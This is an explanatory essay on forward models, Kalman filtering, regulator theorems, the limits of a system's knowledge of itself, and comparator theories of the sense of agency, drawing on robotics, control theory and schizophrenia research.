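An estimate made only by adding up commands would become less certain with every step, while one based only on the senses would have a variance of 4 throughout. When the system uses both, the estimate at first depends mostly on the commands, because the system has only just left a known starting position. The senses gain weight as prediction errors build up.

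Wolpert and colleagues explain the changing overestimate by assuming that the forward model slightly exaggerates how far a force will carry the hand. This error accumulates early in the movement, and sensory feedback gradually removes it. In a companion conference paper, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan argue that only a combination of outgoing commands and incoming signals can fully account for the data. Their Kalman filter includes the simpler methods as special cases, so they could compare all of them within one model.

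They took the results as direct support for an internal model of the arm. The fit shows that people's answers are consistent with a filter of this kind, but any other process that relied on prediction early and on the senses later would give a similar pattern, though it would still need to use the commands. In this experiment, people estimated the position of the arm, which is a state of the plant.

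### Readings about the past

The filter as described assumes that each reading arrives without delay. If readings arrive late, the filter can correct its estimate of the state at the time the reading was taken, then add the expected effects of the commands sent since, much as the controller reaching for the cup did.

Suppose the reading of 18 cm refers to the hand's position 200 ms ago, and the controller has since sent commands of +4 and +2. The corrected estimate for that earlier moment is 16.5 cm with a variance of 2. Adding the two commands gives an estimated present position of 22.5 cm. Each command adds 1 to the variance, which brings it to 4, so the typical error is 2 cm.

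Without copies, the estimate for the earlier moment is 16.4 cm with a variance of 3.2. Each later step adds 12 for the unknown command and 1 for process noise, which brings the variance to 29.2 and the typical error to more than 5 cm. The copy therefore becomes more useful as the delay grows. An alternative, used in the Smith predictor and the two-part model of Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, is to leave the present estimate alone and hold back a copy of each prediction until the matching reading arrives. Either way, the controller has to store its recent commands or predictions and match them to the delay. Otherwise, it will correct errors it has not made.

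### Running the model without moving

A forward model needs a command as input, but the command doesn't have to reach the muscles. The philosopher Rick Grush made this the basis of a general theory in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004). He calls a forward model that runs alongside the body an emulator. During ordinary movement, the same command drives the body and the emulator, and the senses keep the emulator accurate. During motor imagery, when a person only imagines moving, the brain stops the command before it reaches the muscles and sets the Kalman gain to zero. The emulator then runs on the commands alone and produces a series of predicted sensations.

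For example, someone whose hand rests at 16.5 cm might imagine three movements of 5 cm. The predict step puts the imagined hand at 31.5 cm and raises the variance from 2 to 5, while the real hand stays still.

Other researchers had proposed that motor imagery is just activity in the brain's motor areas with the output blocked. Grush objects that a motor command is an instruction to muscles and is not by itself an image of a moving arm. The same command moves a tired or loaded arm less than a fresh one. To imagine the movement, the brain has to convert the command into its consequences, which is what an emulator does. Grush also applies the idea to phantom limbs. Some amputees feel they can move the missing limb, while others feel it is frozen. Frozen phantoms seem more common in people whose limb was paralysed before the amputation. On his account, commands to the paralysed limb had no effect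 for so long that the emulator learned to predict no movement. The pattern comes from clinical observation and is open to other explanations, but a theory of imagery without a learned model would not predict it.

Imagery creates a problem that ordinary control does not. While the emulator runs on its own, it estimates that the hand is at 31.5 cm. If the circuits that steer real movements used that estimate, they would compute the next reach from the wrong starting position. The brain therefore needs either a separate estimate of the real hand or a signal that marks the current run as imaginary. Such a signal concerns what the controller is doing, since the arm is in the same state whether or not its owner is imagining anything. But the signal could be a simple switch that keeps the two estimates apart, which is much less than a representation of oneself as imagining.

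### Robots that learn what body they have

The forward models discussed so far were given in advance. The robot in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), built by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, had to find its own. It had four legs, motorised joints and tilt sensors, but it started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It first made an arbitrary movement and recorded the sensor readings. An optimisation program then searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings from the same commands, and usually found several quite different ones.

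To choose among the candidate body models, the program looked for a new movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the new readings ruled out some candidates. After several rounds, the program used the best remaining model to work out a way of walking, entirely in simulation, before the robot tried it on the floor. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the model's predictions stopped matching the readings, so the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

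Later robots have learned such models from video. Hu, Lin and Lipson, in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), used brief footage of a robot moving to train neural networks to predict its shape and position in space. The robot could then plan movements with the learned simulation, detect when its body no longer matched the simulation, and recover from damage.

Researchers call these "self-models", but in the terms used here, a robot's model of its own legs is a model of the plant. It describes the lengths and connections of the legs, but not the program that searches for models or chooses a gait. The 2006 robot did use one fact about its controller, how much its candidate models' predictions differed, to determine what to do next. Like the variance in a Kalman filter, this difference measures the system's own uncertainty. The program could use it without a model of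 itself, because it only had to compare the predictions.

### Does good control require a model?

These examples show that models are useful. The stronger claim that they are necessary has circulated since 1970, when the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby published a theorem meant to show it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the theorem were true in the ordinary sense of "model", any animal or machine that controlled something well would have to contain a representation of it, and one that controlled itself well might seem to need a representation of itself.

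The theorem concerns a regulator with responses R and "the rest of the system", with events S. Together a response and an event fix an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. They prove that in the simplest optimal regulator, each event in the system calls forth a single response, so that r = h(s) for some function h. Their sense of "model" is that the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

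An optimal regulator must always bring about the same outcome for a given event s. Suppose a regulator instead responds to s sometimes in a way that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to z₂. If z₁ occurs 60% of the time overall and z₂ 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Choosing the first response a little more often, so that the split became 70 to 30, would lower the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. If several responses to s lead to the same outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without changing the entropy, which makes its response a function of the event.

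Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense and call those "unnecessarily complex", but their title omits the qualification. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system, which no animal has. It also objects that the notion of a model is so weak that a regulator which merely passes on its input would qualify. Even a constant response qualifies. If one setting of a valve gives the same outcome whatever happens upstream, the simplest optimal regulator keeps the valve at that setting, and h maps every event to it. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a 2022 post, therefore calls the result correct but trivial. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that always holds the room at 50 °C has an entropy of zero, the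 best possible score.

Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator must store a genuine model of the system. The regulator receives information in two stages. After the first stage, it must compress what it has learned into as small a memory as possible. The second stage determines which of many tasks it faces, and it must act optimally in each. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would change the best action in at least one task. Then the memory must be equivalent to the probability distribution over those states, given the information from the first stage.

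The Kalman filter, for example, discards every old reading and keeps only m and p, which specify the whole distribution if it is a bell curve. A controller that might next have to reach for any of a hundred cups, with different penalties for missing each, needs both numbers. If it only ever had to press one large button, it could discard nearly all of this information. The repaired theorem therefore requires a regulator to have a model only if its memory is limited and it could face a wide range of tasks. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, extends the original theorem in a different way, by letting chance affect the outcome.

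None of these versions requires the regulator to model itself. Conant and Ashby define S as everything except the regulator, and they conclude from the theorem that the brain must form models "of its environment".

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a separate result that is often mentioned together with the good regulator theorem. The cruise control from the first section shows why it holds. Suppose it had no accumulated state z and simply opened the throttle in proportion to the error:

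u = 0.17 + 0.5(v_r − v).

On a slope that needs 0.4 more throttle, z grows by 4 and the term k_i z supplies the extra 0.4, so the speed error returns to zero. Without z, the car would settle 0.8 m/s below its set speed, because only a continuing error could supply the extra throttle.

In general, when the error is zero, the controller receives no signal about the disturbance but still has to counteract it, so it must produce the required command from its own state. A constant slope requires a state that stays constant when undisturbed, as z does. If the road rose and fell in regular hills, the throttle would have to rise and fall with them while the error stayed at zero, so the controller would need internal states that oscillate at the same frequency.

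*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proves this for linear systems. If a regulator remains stable and keeps the error at zero even when the system's parameters change slightly, it must use feedback of the quantity it regulates. Its feedback loop must also contain a model of the outside process that generates both the goal it tracks and the disturbances. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version that does not assume linearity and uses only sets and functions. The proof follows the reasoning about the hills. During perfect tracking, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. If its states also correspond one to one with those of the outside process, its dynamics must be a copy of that process, which Wonham calls the "outside world".

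This kind of internal model is not a forward model. The cruise control's z does not predict what a command will do, and no one could infer from it how heavy the car is or how its engine responds. The principle therefore does not show that good control requires a forward model, let alone an efference copy. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, remark on how far control theory and neuroscience have diverged in their use of the term "internal model".

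The principle's conditions are also demanding. Sepulchre and colleagues describe integral control, the kind that z provides, as its clearest success, because a model of a constant needs no tuning. For anything more complicated, the controller needs an exact copy of the outside process, which they call unrealistic. If the hills come every 55 seconds and the internal oscillation takes 60, the two drift apart and the error returns. Sepulchre and colleagues suggest that animals may aim only to get discrete events right, without matching the whole signal. In an experiment they cite, researchers stimulated the same cortical neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, its spikes soon fell out of step between trials, but when the same fluctuating current was repeated, it fired at nearly the same moments each time. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet explains how a regulator could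 exploit this.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the principle's assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. The principle assumes that once the system has reached its goal, the controller runs without depending on its input. A controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin violates this assumption because it must keep reacting to the noise. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that, in the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. Without this second assumption, they can still prove that the controller models something, but it now models the full system of environment, plant and controller.

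This is a weaker result about self-models than it appears, because Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a simplified version of a system whose changes stay in step with the original. Their map takes a state of the full system and picks out the controller's part. The controller is included in what it models only because it is part of the full system, just as a clock's hour hand is a simplified version of the entire clock. Baltieri and colleagues stress that the map exists in a designer's description and need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller.

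### Models in the eye of an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take the observer's role further and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. Given a set of acceptable joint states of an agent and its environment, the agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty subset that the pair never leaves after entering it. For any state x of the agent, an observer can list the environmental states that may accompany x within that subset, and treat the list as what the agent "believes" when it is in x. They prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently, in the sense that after each action and sensor reading, the new list contains every possibility that a careful reasoner would still consider open.

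A simple thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C. Once it is cycling, the joint states of the thermostat and room are as follows.

| Thermostat | Room now | Room next | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | On |
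| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | On |

So an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 °C would expect it to be at 20 or 21 °C after another step of heating. If they then learned that it had reached 21 °C, they would adopt the belief that matches "off". The thermostat also switches from "on" to "off" at 21 °C, although it contains no equation for how rooms warm up.

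Some models of this kind are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without changing state. The theorem lets an observer credit the doorstop with a belief, but that belief is always the same and is unconnected to anything that happens in the doorstop. They use this to explain why many simple robots perform well with no apparent model. It also means that Conant and Ashby's practical advice, to begin by building a model, does not follow. Both the thermostat and the doorstop satisfy the theorem, though only the thermostat's state carries information about the room.

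The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its own temperature within limits. Virgo and colleagues prove that even then the model is of the environment, because the attributed beliefs are always about what lies outside the agent, wherever the observer draws the boundary. An observer who takes the whole animal as the agent will attribute to it beliefs about the weather. An observer who takes only its nervous system as the agent counts the body as part of the environment, so the attributed beliefs will also cover blood temperature and limb position.

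## What a controller cannot find out about itself

A controller with good sensors, an accurate forward model and a copy of every command still cannot find out some things about itself. An extra sensor or a different command can close some of these gaps. Others exist because the part that monitors the system is small or belongs to the system it monitors, and better equipment cannot close those completely.

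### States that the readings cannot separate

Engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its inputs and records its outputs over time can work out its state. For linear systems there is a simple test. In matrix form, the model used for the Kalman filter, without its noise, is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k).

If there are no commands, the successive readings are C x(0), CA x(0), CA² x(0) and so on. Each reading gives another equation for the same unknown starting state. With n state variables, the observability matrix stacks the rows C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that the readings give n independent equations. Taking more than n readings does not help, because every later row is a linear combination of these.

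Suppose a hand moves along a line at a constant speed and a sensor reads only its position. The state consists of the position and the velocity, in centimetres per step. The sensor picks out the position, so the first row is (1 0). The next position is the old position plus the velocity, so the second row is (1 1):

| | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 0 |
| Second reading | 1 | 1 |

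The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If the readings are 10 and 13, the controller can calculate, without a velocity sensor, that the hand started at 10 cm and moves 3 cm per step. But the test does not account for noise. If each reading has a typical independent error of 1 cm, the velocity calculated from two readings has a typical error of about 1.4 cm per step.

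Now suppose the hand stays where it is unless a command moves it, and the sensor has a constant bias, so that each reading is the true position plus a fixed error. The unknowns are the position and the bias:

| | Position | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 1 |
| Second reading | 1 | 1 |

The second equation repeats the first, so the rank is 1. A reading of 18 cm is consistent with either a hand at 18 cm and an accurate sensor, or a hand at 15 cm and a sensor that reads 3 cm too high.

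An efference copy does not help here. If the controller commands a movement of +5, the reading rises to 23 whether the hand went from 18 to 23 or from 15 to 20, and the copy correctly predicts the rise in both cases. In the equations, the command adds a known amount to the second reading, and subtracting that amount gives the first equation again. The rank test already assumes a perfect copy, because it treats all inputs as known.

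A Kalman filter for this system would still produce separate estimates of position and bias, but however many readings it took, the split between them would depend on its initial variances. To tell them apart, the controller needs other evidence, such as a second sensor without the same bias or contact with an object at a known position. Many machine tools get such a reference by moving to a switch at a fixed point when they start up.

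### A weak actuator or an outside push

An actuator is the part that turns commands into movement, such as a motor or a muscle. Suppose a controller sends a command of 5 and the sensors correctly report a movement of 3. The actuator may be working at 60% of its strength, or something outside may have pushed the limb back by 2. Sending 5 again produces 3 again in both cases, provided that any push is constant. A command of 10 separates them:

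| | Command of 5 | Command of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator at 60%, no push | 3 | 6 |
| Healthy actuator, constant push of −2 | 3 | 8 |

If g is the actuator's strength, u the command and d the push, the movement is g u + d. Commands of 5 and 10 give the rows (5 1) and (10 1), which are independent, while two commands of 5 give the same row twice. Unlike in the sensor example, the controller needs the efference copy here, because each row contains the command.

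The test works only if the push stays the same. If the push grew to −4 during the second command, a healthy actuator would also produce a movement of 6. Repeating the test with commands in random order makes such a coincidence unlikely, but the controller could not distinguish a force that always grew in proportion to the command from a weak actuator.

A system that cannot vary its commands cannot run this test. The cruise control has this problem while it holds a steady speed. On a slope that needs 0.4 more throttle, the setting rises from 0.17 to 0.57. On a level road, an engine that had lost about 70% of its force would need the same 0.57 to keep the same speed. The speed, the throttle and the controller's accumulated error z would be the same in both cases, so even a complete record of steady driving would not reveal the fault. Briefly adding 0.1 to the throttle would reveal it, because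 a healthy engine would accelerate the car more than three times as hard as the faulty one. But this test disturbs the speed that the cruise control is meant to keep constant. A controller may have to do its job slightly worse for a moment to learn about its own condition, and it may be unable to learn this where a trial command would be dangerous.

People face the same ambiguity. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*, give the example of spilled coffee, which can result from overestimating the strength of one's arm or underestimating the weight of the cup. One way to handle a single error is to divide it among the possible causes according to how uncertain each one is. Suppose a movement falls short by 2, and the controller expects actuator errors with a variance of 3 and outside pushes with a variance of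 1. If both follow bell curves around zero, the best estimate attributes 1.5 of the shortfall to the actuator and 0.5 to a push. If a push actually caused the whole shortfall, the controller will now treat a healthy actuator as weak.

Some experiments suggest that the nervous system attributes errors in roughly this way. *Motor Control* describes one in which people steered a single cursor with both hands, which they could not see, while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path. Although neither hand had caused the error, the non-dominant hand corrected more and adapted more on the next trial. In follow-up experiments, the hand with more recent errors learned more. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* reports a clearer misattribution. When a force disturbed people's arm movements, their senses adapted too, although the senses had not been in conflict. A Bayesian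 model had predicted this, because the nervous system is uncertain about where an error comes from.

What a person learns from an error should also depend on what they blame for it. They should adjust their control of one arm if they blame that arm, but of both arms if they blame the world. *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning* shows how hard this is to test. In its experiment, one plausible assumption about how people assign blame predicted weaker transfer between the arms for forward reaches, while another predicted the opposite.

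### A monitor smaller than the controller

Suppose a controller's state takes 10 bits to describe, and a monitor inside the machine has 4 bits to report it. The controller has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the monitor has 2⁴ = 16 possible reports. Each report covers 64 states on average, so the monitor cannot always identify the controller's exact state, even with perfect signals.

The designer can choose what the monitor leaves out. The monitor could report four of the ten bits exactly and ignore the other six. If the ten bits represent a number from 0 to 1,023, it could report which of 16 equal ranges the number falls in. Or it could identify 15 dangerous states individually and give the same report for the other 1,009. The best choice depends on how the rest of the system will use the report. A self-model therefore has to compress information, as some theories suppose the brain does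 in a simplified model of its own attention. The compression can leave out details that matter for a purpose nobody planned for.

The monitor could send all 10 bits of the controller's state in three 4-bit reports, as long as the state does not change in the meantime. But something has to store those 10 bits. If the store is part of the controller, it makes the controller larger, and a complete description of the controller must include the store's contents. Enlarging the store to hold that description would enlarge the controller again.

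### An observer inside the system it observes

This regress suggests a more general limit. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance plays a part in how they change.

Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, restates the central step. The observer is part of a larger system, and each state of that system fixes a state of the observer. What the observer can tell about the system at a given moment depends on the observer's own state at that moment, including its memory. If two states of the system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart. Such a pair exists whenever something in the system can vary while the observer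 stays the same. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls the reason obvious for classical systems: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. This argument resembles the one from capacity, but it does not depend on counting bits, so it also applies to systems with infinitely many states.

The theorem still allows a monitor to identify the state of the whole system when only some states can occur. Suppose a system consists of a one-bit monitor and a one-bit controller, so its possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the monitor's bit written first. If the monitor's bit is 0, the system may be in state 00 or 01. While a working wire copies the controller's bit to the monitor, only 00 and 11 occur, so the monitor's bit reveals the state of the whole system. But if the wire breaks and the system ends up in 01, the monitor is in the same state as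 in 00 and cannot detect the fault.

A monitor can therefore have accurate and even complete information about the rest of a controller under normal conditions, but it cannot also distinguish those conditions from every way they might fail. An outside observer with enough capacity could distinguish all four states, because Breuer's theorem applies only to observers that are part of the system.

In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) asks whether an observer can check its own accuracy. In his model, an observer answers yes-or-no questions about the properties of a system. It observes a property perfectly if its answer is right whatever state the system is in. Aerts also assumes that an observer that can test for a property can test for its absence, by entering a state in which it gives the opposite answers.

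Suppose an observer tries to determine whether it perfectly observes one of its own properties. Because it is examining itself, it changes the state under examination when it reverses its answers. In that changed state it answers "no, I am not a perfect observer". But if this answer is correct, the observation was perfect and the answer should have been "yes". Aerts compares the contradiction to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

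By Aerts's strict standard, one wrong answer in one possible state makes an observer imperfect. He accepts that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability, but he argues that they cannot establish by their own observation that they observed perfectly. A second observer could check the first, but would then need checking too.

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) adds a physical obstacle, in a simplified theory based on classical mechanics. Its agents are mechanical systems with direct access to only one kind of variable in themselves. When an agent measures an object, the agent's own momentum disturbs the object by an unknown amount. The agent can't correct for this by measuring its momentum, because the part of it that makes the new measurement also has an unknown momentum. The agent therefore can't learn exactly what state the object was in before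 the measurement, although it may still have enough information about that state at some point during the measurement. This limit matters little for most controllers, since a computer can copy a stored number without changing it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about a system can become false when the system receives it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, based an argument about free choice on this in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is completely deterministic, and imagined a scientist who could write a full description of a person's brain and predict from it what the person will do. MacKay asked whether the person would be right to believe that description.

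Donald MacKay assumed that what people believe affects the state of their brains. If a scientist gives someone a complete description of their present brain state and they come to believe it, their brain changes and the description is no longer accurate. The scientist could instead write a description that would become accurate once the person believed it, but it would be inaccurate unless they did, so they would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that people are never unconditionally required to believe a complete description of their own present brain state, even if an outsider's description is entirely correct. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* calls this his theory of logical relativity.

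A machine can show the same pattern. Suppose a controller will turn a dial to 20 if it receives no prediction of the dial's setting, and otherwise to 20 plus half the predicted value. An outside observer who keeps quiet can correctly predict 20. If the observer tells the controller "20", the dial goes to 30. A prediction of 40 comes true if the controller uses it, because 20 + 40/2 = 40. But if the controller ignores that prediction, the dial goes to 20 and the prediction is false, so ignoring it is not an error either.

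A prediction can sometimes allow for its own effect on the machine that receives it. Suppose the machine sets a dial that has a lowest and a highest setting. If the dial's final position varies continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction will come true when announced. This doesn't work for a machine that can turn only left or right and always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, though an observer who doesn't tell the machine the prediction can still predict it perfectly. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves that inference devices have limits whatever the laws of physics are. It compares these limits to the halting theorem, which shows that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

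MacKay's argument applies only when believing a prediction can change what it predicts. A person can safely believe a forecast of something that the belief will not affect, such as a reflex, and can agree afterwards that the scientist's secret prediction was right. The argument also does not apply to ordinary forward models, which predict only what will happen if the controller sends a certain command, for example that a command of 5 will take the hand from 10 to 15 cm. The controller can use this prediction to reject the command without making the prediction false. The argument does apply to a model that predicts which command the controller will choose, when the choice depends on that prediction.

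### The command and the process that chose it

It can be hard to tell from a copy of a command how the command was chosen, but the cruise control is an easy case. When the speed error is zero, the throttle setting is 0.1 times z, so a setting of 0.57 means z is 5.7. Any process that received a copy of the throttle command and the speed error, and had the right constants, could work out the controller's stored state exactly.

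That works because only one number is missing. In the earlier example of reaching for a cup, the controller commanded a movement of half the distance that seemed to remain. A command of 5 cm could mean that the cup was at 30 cm and the controller estimated that the hand was at 20 cm, or that the cup was at 20 cm and the estimate was 10 cm. A process could recover the goal if it received the estimate as well as the efference copy, but not from the copy alone.

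A controller's goal, estimate and command together may not reveal how it computed the command. One controller might subtract the hand's position from the cup's position and halve the result. Another might find the midpoint between the hand and the cup, then subtract the hand's position. With the cup at 30 and the hand at 20, the first computes (30 − 20)/2 = 5 and the second computes 25 − 20 = 5. Because the two methods always give the same command, a process that received copies of all of a controller's inputs and commands could not determine which method the controller used. It would need a signal from inside the computation, such as the intermediate value, which is 10 in the first controller and 25 in the second.

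Taking the copy from an earlier stage moves this limit but does not remove it. The copy in the monkey's eye-movement pathway carries the direction and length of the coming saccade, but not why the monkey is about to look there. A bright flash, a remembered reward or a habit could produce the same saccade and the same copy.

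## Recognising an action as one's own

A copy of a command may reveal little about why the controller chose it, but it shows that there was a command. An arm can rise because its owner lifted it or because someone else did, and the two usually feel different. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action the **sense of agency**. They distinguish it from the sense of ownership, the feeling that the moving arm is one's own. When a doctor lifts a patient's relaxed arm, the patient has a sense of ownership but no sense of agency.

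Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, argued that people's awareness of their movements draws on commands to the muscles as well as signals from the skin and muscles. From this they developed what researchers now call the comparator account of the sense of agency.

### Two comparisons

*Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes two comparisons. Suppose the goal is to move the hand 10 cm forward. An inverse model finds a command, and a forward model uses the efference copy to predict where that command will take the hand. Before the hand moves, the system compares this prediction with the goal, and if they differ, the command needs changing. The forward model also predicts what the movement will feel like. Once the hand moves, the system compares this prediction with the actual sensory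 input. It classifies the matching part of the input as self-produced and weakens it.

The sense of agency depends on the second comparison. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) gives a strict version of this account, in which the feeling arises if and only if the predicted and actual sensory input match. The table applies this version to a hand movement, with distances in centimetres.

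| Situation | Goal | Predicted | Felt | Result of the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches and nothing interferes | 10 | 10 | 10 | Match |
| A friend moves her relaxed hand | 0 | 0 | 10 | Mismatch of 10 |
| She sends too weak a command | 10 | 8 | 8 | Match |
| She reaches and a friend pushes her hand further | 10 | 10 | 14 | Mismatch of 4 |

The third row shows why the account doesn't rely on comparing the goal with the result. A reach that falls short is still the person's own, and the second comparison gives that answer. The strict version has more trouble with the fourth row, because it implies that she has no sense of agency at all, although she would probably say that she reached and someone pushed her. A comparator that passes on the size of the mismatch could support that answer, but one that only tests for a match could not.

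Timing is another difficulty. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet found that people report starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before it actually starts. Blakemore and colleagues conclude that awareness of starting a movement depends on its predicted consequences, because no feedback is available yet. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that the same finding counts against the comparator account, because if people feel that they are acting before they move, the feeling can't come from a comparison with feedback. Carruthers replies that Libet's participants gave the time from memory, so their sense of agency may have arisen after the movement and been assigned to an earlier moment.

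These two responses to Libet lead to different theories. In one, a prediction is enough for the experience of acting, while the other also requires a match.

### Tickling and pressing

The best-known evidence for the second comparison is that people can't easily tickle themselves. In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand, and a second robotic arm moved a piece of foam across the right palm in the same way. Without telling the participants, the experimenters delayed the foam by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the touch tickled. The touch also tickled more the further the experimenters rotated the foam's direction of movement away from the hand's.

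The sensation changed with how closely the touch matched the motor command in time and space, as expected if a forward model predicts the touch. The left hand's movement and the foam's stroke were the same at every delay, so neither explains the change.

People also feel force less strongly when they produce it themselves. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), whose work Carruthers cites, had a motor press on a participant's finger and asked the participant to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. Participants pressed too hard. If self-produced pressure felt half as strong as outside pressure, for example, a person would need 4 newtons to match a push of 2 newtons. Participants were more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick, probably because the forward model had no well-practised prediction of the joystick's effect.

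These experiments measure how strong a sensation feels, which can change without any change in the sense of agency. None of the participants in the robot experiment noticed a delay, and presumably they all still believed they were moving the foam, even when it tickled more. A mismatch of 300 milliseconds therefore weakened the cancellation but apparently did not make the touch seem like someone else's doing.

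Sato and Yasuda (2005) asked participants directly about agency. Participants learned which of two tones followed each of two buttons, then pressed the buttons and were asked to rate from 0 to 100 their sense that they had produced the tone. They gave 100 when the expected tone came at the expected time, and significantly lower ratings when the tone was wrong or late. In a second experiment, participants pressed a button in response to a signal, but on some trials a computer played the tone at the participant's average reaction time, whether or not they had pressed. When the tone happened to coincide with the press, participants tended to claim it as their own. Carruthers counts both results as support for the comparator account, since ratings fell when the prediction failed and rose when it came true by accident.

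However, the participants were judging whether their button press had caused the tone, and were never in doubt about who had pressed the button. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that most studies overlook the distinction between agency over a movement and agency over an event in the environment, and that the standard experiments measure only agency over events. They propose a simpler theory for movements, in which a person feels that she moved because a signal from her motor system indicates that she did, with no comparison needed. They argue that this theory explains agency over movements as well as the comparator account does.

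Both theories use information from the command, so internal signals matter in either case. They differ on what happens when a movement starts normally but feels wrong. The sense of having moved should weaken if it depends on a comparator, but stay the same if it depends on the motor signal alone.

### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is making their movements. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The movements usually fit the patient's intentions, which distinguishes this delusion from anarchic hand, a condition in which a hand performs actions its owner does not want. One woman with anarchic hand found that her hand had picked up a pencil and was scribbling, and complained that it would not do what she wanted.

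Blakemore and colleagues explain the delusion as a failure of the forward model's prediction. The patient forms a goal and the command achieves it, but because the prediction is faulty, the system doesn't weaken the resulting sensations, and it classifies them as coming from outside. The patient knows what he meant to do and that it happened, but he doesn't feel that he did it. In terms of the table, the goal and the felt movement are both 10, but the prediction is missing or wrong.

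Several experiments fit this explanation. Blakemore and colleagues asked psychiatric patients and healthy people to compare a touch they produced themselves with one an experimenter produced, both delivered by a lever that moved a piece of foam over the left palm. Healthy people, and patients without delusions of control or related symptoms such as hearing voices, found their own touch less ticklish, intense and pleasant. Patients with those symptoms reported no difference, whatever their diagnosis. In a later force-matching study by Shergill and colleagues, people with schizophrenia were more accurate than healthy people because they exceeded the target force by less. That study did not analyse which symptoms were associated with the difference.

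Frith and Done (1989) used a video game in which players moved a joystick left or right to fire at a target. The experimenters kept changing which way the joystick worked, so players often fired in the wrong direction. In one version the bullet was invisible for two seconds and then appeared for 0.8 seconds. Patients with delusions of control made no more errors than the other groups, but they were less likely to correct an error while the bullet was invisible, when they had to rely on knowing which way they had just moved.

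That knowledge could have come from a prediction or from the feeling of the movement. The game does not show which source had failed, but the tickling results suggest it was the prediction. Brain imaging adds some support. *Exploring psychotic symptoms* reports unusually high activity in the left inferior parietal cortex when patients with acute psychosis made movements themselves. It interprets this as a sign that the brain was not weakening the expected sensations, although overactivity in one region could have other causes.

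Daprati and colleagues (1997) asked people to move a hidden hand while they watched a screen that showed either their own hand or an experimenter's. When the experimenter made the same movement, patients who had delusions of control or heard voices were especially likely to say the hand was theirs. This result is awkward because it is the reverse of what happens in delusions of control, in which patients attribute their own movements to someone else.

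Carruthers answers that patients doing the task must compare the movement they see with a non-visual estimate of the movement they made. Without a good prediction, that estimate is poor, so they may miss small differences and mistake the experimenter's hand for their own. Poor prediction would then explain both why patients lack a sense of agency and why they too often claim the movements on the screen as theirs.

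People with damage to the parietal lobe make the same error without having delusions of control. Some moved clumsily, saw the experimenter perform the movement well, and remarked that they had done better than before. Carruthers suggests that they lack access to the feeling of their movements, and that a match between predicted and actual visual input is enough to preserve their sense of agency. But in Sato and Yasuda's experiment, a wrong tone lowered the ratings even though everything the participants saw was as expected. The comparator account has no rule for which sense should count in a given case, and Carruthers admits that the account needs adjusting from one case to the next.

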